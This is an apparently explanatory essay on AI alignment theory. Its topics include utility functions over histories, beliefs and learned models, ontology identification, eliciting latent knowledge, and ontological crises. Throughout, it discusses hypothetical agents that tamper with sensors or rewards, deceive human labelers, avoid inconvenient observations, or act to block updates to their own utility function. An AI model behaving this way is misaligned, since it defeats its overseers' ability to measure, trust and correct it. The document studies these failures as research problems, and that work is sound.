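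For the robot in the dirty room, the experiment could be to remove any tape, look at the room and score 1 if it is clean. The robot would then gain nothing by taping the camera. If the experiment were only to read the camera, taping it would be as attractive as before. The designer's choice of experiment therefore matters as much as the choice of U did for Dewey.

Kosoy's definition is also a problem for anyone who wants the agent to value the real world. A permanent simulation of a clean house that passed every test the robot could make would be the same instrumental state as a real clean house, so it would have the same reward. Kosoy also defines "semi-instrumental" functions, which depend on the history as well, so the simulation could have a lower reward if the robot remembers entering it. But every policy is optimal for some semi-instrumental function, so saying that an agent maximizes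 one doesn't rule out any behavior, which is also the problem with utility over histories.

Death causes a similar problem. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* gives the example of a robot bodyguard that can save someone only by blocking bullets with its body. If a dead agent receives the same blank observation forever, all deaths are the same instrumental state, whether or not the person survives. The reward function then can't assign a higher reward to a useful sacrifice than to a pointless one. Allowing unobservable rewards would solve this, but the agent would no longer be guaranteed to learn to do well.

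### Histories that stop

Defining utility over histories also raises a problem when histories can end. AIXI's prior includes programs that may stop producing output, and no algorithm can identify all of them in advance. Such a program might give a history a probability of 0.5 and all its possible continuations a total of only 0.4. Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing 0.1.

On the first interpretation, the missing probability is the probability that the agent dies, and the designer has to give finite histories a utility too. The utility function can then assign value to the bodyguard's sacrifice, to the extent that the history up to that moment indicates it will work. On the second, the agent doesn't know what comes next. Wyeth and Hutter then consider every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and use the one with the lowest expected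 utility.

The choice of what utility depends on can reverse an agent's decision. In one example, a safe action always gives a reward of 1, and a risky one gives 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. Rewards at successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Interpretation of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| Death, after which nothing counts | 1 | 2/3 |
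| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 1 | 4/3 |

The pessimistic agent takes the risk because even the worst continuation in this environment gives a reward of 1 at every step. If a reward of 0 were possible, the two interpretations would agree. If all rewards were negative, an agent that treated the missing probability as death would want to die, since death would end the negative rewards. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability corresponds to death, and they admit that ignorance doesn't by itself justify pessimism.

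Wyeth and Hutter also show that some utility functions have no best policy. Suppose an agent can press a button once, for a reward of 1 − 1/t at step t. It should press eventually, but waiting one more step is always better. They exclude such cases by requiring continuity, which here means that events far enough in the future can change the utility only by an arbitrarily small amount. An optimal policy then exists. They say their framework covers Mennen's proposal and one of Hibbard's.

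### Choosing an input

A utility function's input has to contain enough information to distinguish success from tampering, and the latest observation often doesn't. The choice among richer inputs depends mostly on what a designer can specify reliably. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* leaves it to future experiments to determine whether functions of histories or of beliefs are easier to design or train, and suggests that the best functions may use both.

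| Input of the utility function | What the designer must supply | Interference that can remain attractive |
|---|---|---|
| Latest reward or observation (AIXI, goals over readings) | A device that computes the reward, or a goal stated in readings | Replacing the reading |
| Complete history (Dewey, Heinisch) | A score for every sequence of actions and observations | Any deception that the score fails to penalize |
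| Hidden states of the learned model (Hibbard) | A description that picks out the right part of a future model | Tampering that the model mistakes for a change in the world |
| Belief state (*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*) | A function that reads the agent's beliefs correctly | Reaching beliefs that the function misreads, or preserving an old model |
| Environment program (Mennen) | A procedure that finds what matters inside any program | Actions that score well in programs the procedure misreads |
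| Instrumental state (Kosoy) | An experiment and a score for its result | Fooling the experiment, or entering a perfect simulation |

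## How can designers specify utility over a model the agent has not yet learned?

Hibbard's agent needs a description that picks out the right part of its world model, and the designer has to write that description before the model exists. The difficulty depends on what the designer already knows about the environment, and Hibbard distinguishes three cases.

A designer who knows the environment completely can program the model into the agent from the start. Hibbard's example is chess, where the designer has already defined the board and the pieces, so "checkmate" is easy to define too. Designers who know nothing about the environment can't write a model-based utility function because they have nothing to describe. The physical world lies between these extremes. Designers know it contains people, buildings and money, but it is too complex and changes too much for them to program a model of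 it.

### Binding a specification to the model

In the middle case, the designer writes specifications, and the agent later binds them to structures in its learned model. A specification can be text, a picture, a sound recording, a table of numbers or a mathematical description. Hibbard's example is a utility function that is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The designer might supply Smith's name and address, a physical description and some photographs. The agent then has to find the structure in its model that represents Smith, and the part of it that represents his health.

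The agent can bind a specification to its model only after its training period, because before that it has no model to search. Hibbard expects that in many real settings the agent should keep learning after it switches to its permanent utility function, with the training function mixed in or used in alternating periods. The binding may then have to change as the model changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) addresses this problem.

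Sometimes the agent will find no match, perhaps because its model represents crowds and not individuals. Hibbard says that it may then fail, or keep learning in case a match appears. It may also find several matches, such as a father and son with the same name and address. The worst case is a single match that is wrong. Suppose the model has a variable for what John Smith's medical records show, and this variable fits everything the designer wrote about his health. The agent then has no sign of the error, and it can raise its utility by editing the records.

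Hibbard assumes that the utility function includes an algorithm for the matching. He doesn't explain how it would work, but refers to research on recognizing people and objects. Face recognition programs work on images, however, while binding requires finding the person in the model's hidden state. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, warn that object recognition that is only good on average could lead back to wireheading. Hibbard is more hopeful because people seem to manage binding. They learn about the world and attach their motives to parts of what they have learned, such as their mothers. This is evidence that binding is possible, but it doesn't show a designer how to control what gets bound.

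### Variables without labels

In Hibbard's seven-stage example, the specification was "the environment variable that is not observed", and it matched the hidden variable r. That depended on how the agent happened to represent the world. Suppose it had learned a model with a different hidden variable, x, which is 1 when exactly one of r and v is 1:

$$\begin{aligned}
s_t &= x_{t-1} \;\text{ with probability 0.99, and the opposite value otherwise}\\
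v_t &= x_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1}\\
x_t &= s_{t-1} \oplus v_{t-1} \oplus x_{t-1}
\end{aligned}$$

This model gives each sequence of sensor readings the same probability as the original does. But the specification now matches x, which differs from r whenever v is 1, as it is in four of the seven stages. Two agents could have the same utility function and make the same accurate predictions about the readings, yet pursue different goals.

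Hibbard's agent avoids x only because it prefers short models and the rules for x are longer, with three ⊕ operations instead of one. The shortest model is not guaranteed to use the variables people care about. The second model still contains the information about r, since r equals x ⊕ v, but to use it, the designer would have to know which function of two variables to specify.

Specifying utility over a model is much harder when the model is a neural network. Its internal state consists of thousands of unlabeled numbers, and a concept such as "the room is clean" may be spread over many of them. Designers usually can't write down a function that identifies the concept from these numbers. They can label examples and train a program to predict the labels from the internal state, but more than one function may fit the labels.

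Suppose the robot's designers label 1,000 situations as clean or dirty, none of them with tape on the camera. The variable for "the room is clean" and the variable for "the camera reads clean" both match all 1,000 labels, and no number of further examples of this kind would distinguish them. If the designers' specification refers to the reading instead of the room, the robot tapes the camera to make it read clean.

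Including some taped cameras in the examples rules out the second binding, but "the camera reads clean and nothing is stuck to the lens" still fits all of them. A robot with that goal could hold the picture in front of the lens on a stick. Each example excludes only the proxies that disagree with its label, so the designers have to think of a trick before they can train against it.

Alternatively, the agent could keep every candidate that fits, act on an answer only when all of them give the same one, and otherwise ask a person. Taylor and her colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) discuss a method of this kind called KWIK, for "knows what it knows" (Taylor 2016). The robot would ask before taping, because "room" and "reading" give different answers about whether to do it. Under certain conditions, the method asks a finite number of questions and makes no critical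 errors. However, one of the candidates has to be correct, and in 2016 efficient algorithms existed only for simple sets of candidates.

### The pointers problem

All of this assumes that the machine's model contains something that corresponds to what the designer means. In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth questions that assumption. He observes that people care about things they can't see, such as the happiness of strangers they will never meet. They want those strangers to be happy, and falsely believing it would not be enough. But people sense only light and sound, from which they infer trees, cars and other people. The things they value are therefore hidden variables in their own world models.

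A machine meant to help a person has to find out what the variables in that person's model of the world refer to, and some may refer to nothing. Wentworth gives the example of a person who values the happiness of ghosts. This person wants ghosts to actually be happy, but if there are no ghosts, no state of the world could satisfy that wish. The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means.

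Common ways of learning what people want do not solve this problem. Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world contains a mass killing in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world too high. The AI may conclude that people prefer killings that stay out of the news. It would then have learned what makes the person think a world is good, rather than how good the world is by that person's own values.

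If the AI instead asks people to rank its possible actions, they need to predict the results correctly. They also need a world model in which the actions make sense, and a premodern person's world model would not have included genetic engineering. Observing people's choices isn't enough either, because the AI can't learn from them how much a person values the happiness of people that person cannot affect.

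If the machine uses the person's world model, the valued variables keep their meaning, but the machine inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly. If it uses a more accurate model, it predicts well, but the variables may not be defined in that model.

Wentworth called this the main conceptual barrier to alignment, but allowed that many variables do have counterparts. Trees, for example, recur in many places, and examining one helps to predict others, so even an alien with a very different world model could recognize the pattern. The concept of a clean room probably has a counterpart too, unlike that of a ghost, because a good model needs to predict the effects of dirt. It is less clear whether "healthy" has one, and even less clear whether "dignified" does.

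Wentworth and Lorell (2025) make this hope more precise in *Natural Latents*. They consider agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables, and give conditions that guarantee that one agent's variables are functions of the other's. If the conditions hold only approximately, so does the result. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no weaker conditions would guarantee that the variables can be translated in this way. They take people's ability to communicate as evidence that different minds often arrive at similar concepts. Designers still have to find the translation and show that the things they want to specify meet the conditions.

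### The diamond maximizer

*Diamond maximizer*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, uses a precise goal to test whether binding is difficult only because human values are vague. The task is to write a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond here means carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons. The article calls this an open problem even in a simplified version that removes most difficulties other than binding.

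Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* describes two obstacles. Designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since physics may have undiscovered layers. Even if they know this perfectly, they may not know how the agent's model represents diamonds.

The second obstacle is easiest to see in a version of AIXI that considers every program up to a certain length and running time. Designers know that such a program's outputs are predictions of what the agent's webcam will send, but they don't know what anything else inside the program means. One accurate program might simulate a large universe in which an intelligent civilization evolves and works out what the webcam will show. To count the diamonds in the agent's surroundings, a utility function would have to locate that civilization and decode its thoughts, which might not include a diamond count. Mennen's utility function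 over environment programs would have to do the same.

Designers can avoid this by fixing the representation in advance. Suppose every model the agent may consider is a list of atoms, with carbon marked by the number 6 and each atom followed by the atoms it is bonded to. The utility function then only needs to count the 6s that are followed by exactly four 6s. This makes binding trivial, but the agent can no longer consider the true model of the world, because real atoms consist of smaller particles that obey quantum mechanics.

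According to Arbital, such an agent would explain the results of quantum experiments by supposing that a gigantic computer, built of simple atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls its webcam. It would then try to make diamonds in the imagined world outside that computer. It is unclear what the agent would do in the real world as a result, but there is no reason to expect it to make diamonds there.

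So designers who restrict the set of models to ones they can read risk excluding the correct one, but if they leave the set unrestricted, they may be unable to read the correct model. Arbital suggests looking for a set of models general enough for the real world but with a structure that a utility function can interpret.

### Sandwiches and apricots

Taylor and her colleagues propose pointing at an example of success instead of describing it. A person puts a sandwich in a room while the AI watches, and the designers record the state G that the AI's model assigns to the world at that moment. The utility of any other state S depends on how close it is to G:

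$$U(S) = -\lVert \varphi(S) - \varphi(G) \rVert^2$$

The function φ reduces a state to a short list of features, and U reaches its maximum, zero, when S and G have the same features. The designers have to choose φ instead of defining a sandwich.

Suppose the AI could put a photograph of a sandwich in front of the camera, put a rock of the right weight on the scale, and trick the person into pressing a "food" button. If φ kept only the current sensor readings, this deception would count as complete success. Taylor and her colleagues therefore suggest choosing features that predict future readings for every action the AI might take. Moving the camera would expose the photograph, so the fake and real sandwiches would get different features.

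This fails if the AI can enter a delusion box that simulates every future reading correctly, even when it moves the camera. The paper suggests exploring a requirement that features change slowly. Just before entering the box, the AI could still turn back and see an empty table, so that state is far from G. If the features can't change suddenly, the state inside the box must be far from G too. But a real delivery also takes the features from "no sandwich" to "sandwich" fairly quickly, so the limit on their speed would have to allow that change while preventing a similar one when the AI enters the box.

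Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a way to test whether an agent has learned the intended goal. An AI is supposed to put an apricot on a plate, and a person presses a reward button on seeing one. During training, the designers limit the AI's power so that it can't make fake apricots or reach the button, and can get the reward only by providing a real apricot. The designers then relax the limit, which makes cheating the easier way to get the reward. The AI passes if it uses its greater power to provide apricots more reliably.

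In one approach, the designers would identify the apricot as a hidden cause of the AI's readings while the AI is passive. In another, they would repeatedly relax the limit, first with an extra signal that marks each fake success and then without it, to test whether the AI has learned to avoid fakes in general. In the article, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the second approach easier to try but less promising. The AI might learn only to leave its own reward alone, and would then pursue the wrong thing if somebody else tampered with the button. According to the article, nobody had yet tested the toy problem.

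### Eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study the same task for neural networks in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. They imagine an AI that operates a vault to protect a diamond. A network called the predictor receives camera images and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the actions whose video looks best. Those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

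To predict the video correctly in such a case, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. ARC wants to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The report suggests that honest answers even to narrow questions like this one might be enough to define an acceptable utility function for a very powerful AI. The reporter would then do the job of Hibbard's matching algorithm.

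The obvious method is to train the reporter on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. ARC describes two reporters that this could produce. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into the ones people use. For instance, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator searches the points for the diamond and reports "in the vault" or "in a robber's bag". A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from just the actions and the predicted video.

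For the robot in the dirty room, the two would answer the question "Is the room clean?" as follows:

| Situation | What a person concludes from the video and the actions | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room clean, camera clear | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| Room dirty, camera clear | Dirty | Dirty | Dirty |
| Room dirty, picture taped on crookedly | Dirty | Dirty | Dirty |
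| Room dirty, picture put up by a method nobody can detect | Clean | Dirty | Clean |

The training data can include the first three situations but no correctly labelled example of the fourth, because the people labelling it would get it wrong. Both reporters therefore fit the data perfectly when every label is correct. If people mislabel easier examples, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistakes. With 10 wrong labels in 1,000, the direct translator's answers differ from 10 labels, while the human simulator's match all 1,000. Extra cameras make deception harder, but ARC doesn't want safety to depend on installing sensors faster than an AI can learn to fool them.

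Christiano and colleagues judge a training method by whether anyone can construct a plausible case in which it fails. The simple method fails by this standard, but this doesn't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. They say only that it isn't obvious which reporter training would find.

The same standard rules out some attempted repairs. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, on the theory that a human simulator ignores most of that state. But a reporter could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers would then vary as required without being any more honest. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of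 the world and a person's, which is closely related to ontology identification.

### Rewards from a network's internal features

Some recent experiments use a concept from inside a network as a training signal. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to make the language model Gemma-3-12B-IT state fewer falsehoods. They had Gemma write long factual answers to about 20,000 questions. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the individual claims and used web search to label each one as supported or false. The team then trained probes, small programs that read Gemma's internal activity, to predict these labels.

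The main probe scored a randomly chosen false claim above a randomly chosen supported one 94% of the time. When it flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes estimated whether a retraction or a correction had dealt with the error. Reinforcement learning then ran for 360 steps, using their scores multiplied by ratings for readability and relevance as the reward.

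The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model when it generated 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and chose among them using the probes. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
| Inserting corrections into an answer makes the rest of it more accurate | 35 |
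| Corrections and retractions resolve the false claims themselves | 13 |

The trained model made about as many claims per answer as before, 63.4 compared with 63.6, so it did not improve just by saying less. Most of its scores on standard tests also changed little, although one general knowledge score fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Computing the rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while using Gemini with web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. The probes also chose better corrections than Gemma did by grading its own. With 256 candidates, the difference in success rate was almost 15 percentage points, so Gemma's internal activity contained information that its written grades did not reflect.

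The improvement is large, but much of it did not come from training on the reward, since the untrained model achieved a reduction of roughly 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections. In use, the monitoring caught 56% of false claims, and the system properly fixed or retracted 58% of those, or about a third of all false claims.

It is also unclear which concept the probes track. Gemini labeled the probes' training data and later graded the results, so a probe for "false" and a probe for "Gemini would call this false" would have scored equally well. This is the difference between the direct translator and the human simulator, with Gemini in place of the human. Prasad and colleagues report that they checked the labels extensively by hand, which helps with errors that people can detect. They also argue that simple probes can express fewer unintended solutions than a large reward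 model.

During training, the probes read the activity of a frozen copy of the original model, so Gemma could not raise its reward by changing the activity the probes measured. Prasad and colleagues found no sign that Gemma learned to evade the probes in other ways, but they acknowledge that this might change with further optimization.

*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method that answers yes-or-no questions from a model's activity without any labels, and two that derive rewards for reinforcement learning from signals within the model. Working without labels avoids copying a grader's mistakes, but it also removes the designers' main way of specifying which concept they mean.

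### Is a reward signal easier to design?

The designer of a reward signal doesn't have to know anything about the agent's model, since a measuring device or a person with a button can supply the reward. This can make reward signals seem much less demanding, but Hibbard replies that a reward that accurately guides the agent already represents significant knowledge about the environment. A goal defined over observations requires such knowledge too, so he thinks designers who know nothing would have a problem with any design. The apricot example supports him, since the button is a good guide only if the person pressing it can tell real apricots from fake ones.

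The two approaches can also use the same information. In the experiment with Gemma, Gemini's verdicts trained the probes, but they could have served directly as rewards at a much higher cost. A reward must be right in every situation the agent can bring about, for as long as the agent operates, while labels for a binding only have to be right when the designers collect them, provided they single out the intended structure. If they do, the robot then gains nothing by fooling the camera or its owner. If they single out the camera reading instead, the robot tapes the camera, just as a reward maximizer would.

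In other respects, a bad binding is worse than a bad reward. Designers can log rewards and compare them with what happened, but a binding connects the utility function to a model they may be unable to read. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also implies that a realistic agent will protect its utility function, including any mistake in it. Hibbard's training period lets designers check the binding before the agent switches to its permanent utility function, but only in situations they can set up and judge themselves.

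According to Taylor and her colleagues, the designer of an agent that learns its utility function, like Dewey's or Hibbard's, must supply a format for states of the world, a prior over utility functions, and a rule for using observations to judge which function is right. Everitt and Hutter's agent treats rewards as evidence about the utility function, which makes the rule easier to specify, but its designers still have to supply the format and the prior.

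## What happens to the utility function when the world model changes?

Suppose the designers have bound "the room is clean" in the robot's utility function to the right variable in its first world model. As the robot learns, it eventually replaces that model with a better one. If the new model has no such variable, the robot knows more about the room but can no longer score it.

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (Peter de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal refers to states or objects in its old ontology and may have no defined meaning in the new one. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it can't evaluate the results of its actions, so it can't plan.

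De Blanc gives the example of an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility depends on the temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The formula for utility has now lost its inputs, even though nothing in the region has changed.

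AIXI never has an ontological crisis, because it maximizes reward regardless of what it believes causes that reward. De Blanc still rejects this approach, because a reward is only a proxy for the changes people want. Ontological crises are therefore a drawback of basing utility on a model.

The same discovery can disrupt some goals more than others. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes an egoist, who cares only about their own pleasure, and a utilitarian, who cares about everyone's. Both come to accept the philosopher Derek Parfit's argument that personal identity is a matter of degree, so they stop believing in a single "future self". This changes little for the utilitarian, but a reasonable egoist will start to care somewhat about people who are "partially them", and the two may end up with more similar values.

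### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc uses small models of a standard kind. After each action, the model moves to a new hidden state with certain probabilities, and that state determines the probability of each sensor reading. When the model changes, the agent's possible actions and sensor readings stay the same, and only the hidden states and the rules governing them change.

Instead of writing a new utility function, he looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. Each new state gets the average score of the old states it corresponds to:

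$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \varphi(s' \mid s)\; U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

Here φ(s′ | s) is the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state s′. If a new state has probability 0.7 of corresponding to an old state with utility 1, and probability 0.3 of corresponding to one with utility 0, its utility is 0.7.

De Blanc wants the map to depend only on how the two models behave, whatever names their states have. Two models that are almost the same should get a map that is almost one-to-one. He expects the old and new models to resemble each other because both describe the same reality. So he adds a second map ψ, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model stand in for the other. The pair minimizes

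$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi\, T_0^x\, \varphi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\, \varphi\big)\\
+\;&\sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \varphi\, T_1^x\, \psi\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\, \psi\big)
\end{aligned}$$

T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ contain the probabilities that action x leads from one state to another in the old and new models. A₀ and A₁ contain the probabilities of each reading in each state. D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and it is 0 when they agree. To compare the effects of an action, φ translates a new state into old ones, the old model predicts what happens next, and ψ translates the prediction back. The result should match the new model's own prediction. The terms with A do the same for the sensor readings, and the lower line repeats both comparisons in the other direction. (De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in the terms for readings, which makes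 the matrices impossible to multiply. The version above follows his explanation.)

De Blanc tests the method on an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. His program starts from random maps and improves them in small steps. It finds several local optima, which are maps that no small change would improve. The table below shows the best result from ten runs, and its last column shows how the same map would affect a different goal.

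| New place | Corresponding old place | Utility if the goal was "right end" | Utility if the goal was "third from the left" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent goes to the right end, as he thought it should. But an agent that had to stand third from the left would now walk to the fourth place. In the old corridor, the third place from the left was also the place next to the right end. In the longer corridor, these two descriptions refer to different places, and nothing in either model shows which description the designer had in mind.

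De Blanc also observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers it. This overstates the result for the middle place of the five, which returns to itself with probability 0.276 and otherwise almost always becomes one of its neighbours.

Because the translation averages the utilities of old states, no new state can score higher than the best old state or lower than the worst. If the robot adopts a new model in which its cleaning fluid poisons people, the translation can't score a poisoned house any lower than a dirty one.

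A more serious problem arises when the old model was wrong about the sensors. Suppose the robot's old model had only two states, "clean" and "dirty", which the camera seemed to tell apart perfectly. When the robot taped a picture over the lens, the reading changed to "clean", so the old model treated taping as a way of cleaning. The new model adds a third state, a dirty room behind a taped camera. De Blanc's criterion matches this state to the old "clean" because it produces the reading "clean", which the old "dirty" would fail to predict. The taped room therefore gets a utility of 1, even though the new model represents it as dirty.

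De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it covers only one class of models and would need too much computation for large ones. He leaves open what to do when the agent gets new sensors or motors, when the old and new models divide time into steps of different lengths, or when a model has continuous states. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their own ontologies change.

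### One old state, many new ones

Now suppose the robot's old model distinguishes only clean rooms, with utility 1, from dirty rooms, with utility 0. Its new model represents the number of dust particles in a room, from 0 to 100. Every room the robot classed as clean had between 0 and 5 particles, and every room it classed as dirty had between 80 and 100.

A strict rule, "clean if below 10", and a loose rule, "clean if below 50", both reproduce all the old classifications. The robot has two plans. Plan A will certainly leave 30 particles. Plan B leaves none with probability 0.8 and 90 otherwise.

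| How the robot scores the new states | Plan A | Plan B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rule: 1 if below 10, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.8 | B |
| Loose rule: 1 if below 50, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.8 | A |
| Utility falls evenly from 1 at 5 particles to 0 at 80 | 0.67 | 0.8 | B |

The robot chooses A exactly when it values a room with 30 particles at more than 0.8, and no past room helps determine that value.

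The gap in the records may matter because the robot has no reason to keep making the rooms it used to make. If removing each particle takes a little effort, the robot with the loose rule will aim for 49 particles and the robot with the strict rule for 9, and neither has seen such a room before. A finer model gives the robot finer control, which it will use to move towards the boundary of its rule, where the old records give the least support.

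Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of change model splintering. A finer model replaces a coarse one, and a single state of the coarse model corresponds to many states of the finer one. One of his examples is honour, which people at various times treated as one clear concept, though it combined personal integrity, reputation, the privileges of rank and chastity, among other things. Someone who had promised to act honourably could easily keep the promise while these required the same actions, but would have to choose between them once they required different ones.

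*Technical model refinement formalism*, which a later post has mostly superseded, aims to represent the move from one imperfect model to another. It describes each model by its features, the environments it covers and a probability distribution. For the robot, the features change from "clean or dirty" to a particle count, and the distribution reflects that rooms so far have had either 0 to 5 particles or 80 to 100. The robot can then notice that Plan A leads to a room that is very unlikely under that distribution, and either ask its owner or choose Plan B, which is worth 0.8 under both rules.

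This is a sensible warning system, but it needs a way to decide which novelties deserve a warning. Once the robot can see particles, it will find that no two rooms have the same arrangement of them. It would never clean anything if it asked about every new arrangement, but to ask only about differences that matter to its owner, it must already know a good deal about what its owner wants.

### Which model should score the future?

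During a crisis, an agent usually isn't sure which model is right. Suppose the robot has cleaned a house by blowing the dust into a vent. In one model, with probability 0.6, the vent leads outdoors, so the house is clean and the utility is 1. In the other, with probability 0.4, the vent leads to the attic, so the utility is 0. The robot can open the attic hatch and look. If it finds dust there and can remove it, the house will be clean, but removing the dust lowers the utility from 1 to 0.95.

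| How the robot uses the two models | Leaves the hatch shut | Looks, but can't clean the attic | Looks, and cleans the attic if necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts with both, scores with whichever is more probable afterwards | 1 | 0.6 | 0.98 |
| Predicts and scores with the one that is more probable now | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Predicts and scores with both, weighted by their probabilities | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.98 |

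The robot in the top row has a reason to leave the hatch shut. If it doesn't look, the outdoor vent remains the more probable model, and the house scores 1 under that model. If it looks, there is a 40% chance that it will end up with a model under which the house scores 0. Even when it could easily fix the problem, it prefers not to look, because 1 is more than 0.98. The robot never alters its utility function, which is a fixed function of the history. It only has to avoid observations that would change which model determines the score.

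The same robot looks for misleading evidence if the outdoor vent has a probability of only 0.4. Leaving the hatch shut is then worth 0, and opening it is worth 0.4. But the attic also has a grimy window. A clean attic always looks clean through the window, and a dusty one looks clean 60% of the time. The robot therefore has a 76% chance of seeing an attic that looks clean (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). If it does, the probability of the outdoor vent rises to about 0.53, which makes that model the more probable one. Looking through the window is therefore worth 0.76, so the robot prefers it to opening the hatch. An agent that keeps one model can't expect to raise its estimate of success by choosing what to observe, but this robot can, because evidence also determines which model scores the result.

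The robot in the bottom row doesn't have this incentive, and it gains from looking only if it can clean the attic.

Hibbard's 2012 formula takes the model from the history that the agent is scoring. When the agent plans, it scores imagined future histories, so on a literal reading it judges each future with the model it would hold by then. That resembles the top row. In his 2015 book, Hibbard writes the utility function with two histories and so removes the ambiguity:

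$$u(h_{\text{now}},\, h) = \text{proc}\big(\lambda(h_{\text{now}})\big)(h)$$

The agent learns the model λ from its history so far, and the designer's procedure, "proc", turns that model into a utility function. The agent uses this function to score every possible future h. This extends current-utility evaluation to the model, so the agent no longer gains by keeping a favourable model in place.

Since Hibbard's agent also predicts using only its present model, it behaves like the robot in the middle row. It assumes the vent leads outdoors and expects a clean attic, so it expects to gain nothing by looking and won't open the hatch if doing so takes any effort. This happens only when the uncertainty is about which model is correct. If a single model assigned probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to the vent's two possible destinations, Hibbard's agent would average over them and behave like the robot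 in the bottom row.

De Blanc suggests removing the distinction by putting all the uncertainty into a single large model. The designers would give utilities for some of its states, and the agent would have to generalize to the rest. He also suggests that, before switching the agent on, programmers could specify utility for one ontology and use a procedure to translate it to every other ontology. The agent would then start with a complete utility function and could average over models without rewriting it. But the programmers would have to describe all the ontologies in advance, and the agent would also start with any errors in the translation.

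### Hibbard's accounts of relearning

Hibbard's agent improves its model using its past history, because using predictions of the future would mean judging the better model with its current one. But in his design, changing the model also changes the utility function, and that change may score poorly under the current utility function.

Suppose the robot currently uses the loose rule and expects its next update to replace it with the strict one. After the update, it will choose Plan B instead of Plan A. By the loose rule, B is worth 0.8 and A is worth 1, so the robot would give up to 0.2 per room to prevent the update.

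Hibbard recognizes this problem in his book. He wants the agent to update its utility function, because a function computed from an approximate model only approximates what the designers intended. But he warns that the agent might calculate that it should remove the updates from its definition. He calls this an inconsistency between the utility function and the agent's definition. It is a form of what Armstrong calls motivated value selection.

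One of his responses is to make the starting function more accurate. A first agent learns a model of the world and reports it, but doesn't act. It learns from the interactions of many separate assistants, each talking to only one person. The designers decide how long it learns and how much computing power it gets, and then build a second agent that uses the finished model to act. This should make later corrections smaller, but it doesn't remove the agent's reason to resist them.

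The second agent should still relearn its model and people's values periodically, perhaps at every step. Hibbard argues that people will change and would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world by people's old values. He points out that his proof of goal preservation doesn't apply to these updates, because they are part of the agent's definition and the agent doesn't choose them. That is correct, but the agent does choose its actions, and some of them might prevent an update.

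Hibbard's preferred solution is a "self-modeling agent", which learns from a record of how its past actions turned out. It scores what followed each action, using the model and the human values from just before that action. It then learns to predict these scores and takes the action with the highest predicted score. Because its model and utility function have changed many times during the record, Hibbard expects the agent to learn the procedure that updates them instead of one fixed function. Updates would then no longer conflict with the agent's aims.

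The agent also checks whether people rate the same events more highly after an action than they did before it. If they do, the action may have worked by changing the people, and the agent records a score of 0. (Hibbard gives three versions of this check. The strictest allows no such increase at any later time.)

The proposal has the right aim, but it relies heavily on the record. If the agent has never blocked an update, the record contains no example of what happens when it blocks one. The agent also chooses actions by predicting a number that its own machinery will calculate, which is worryingly similar to how a reward maximizer works.

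### Rescuing the utility function

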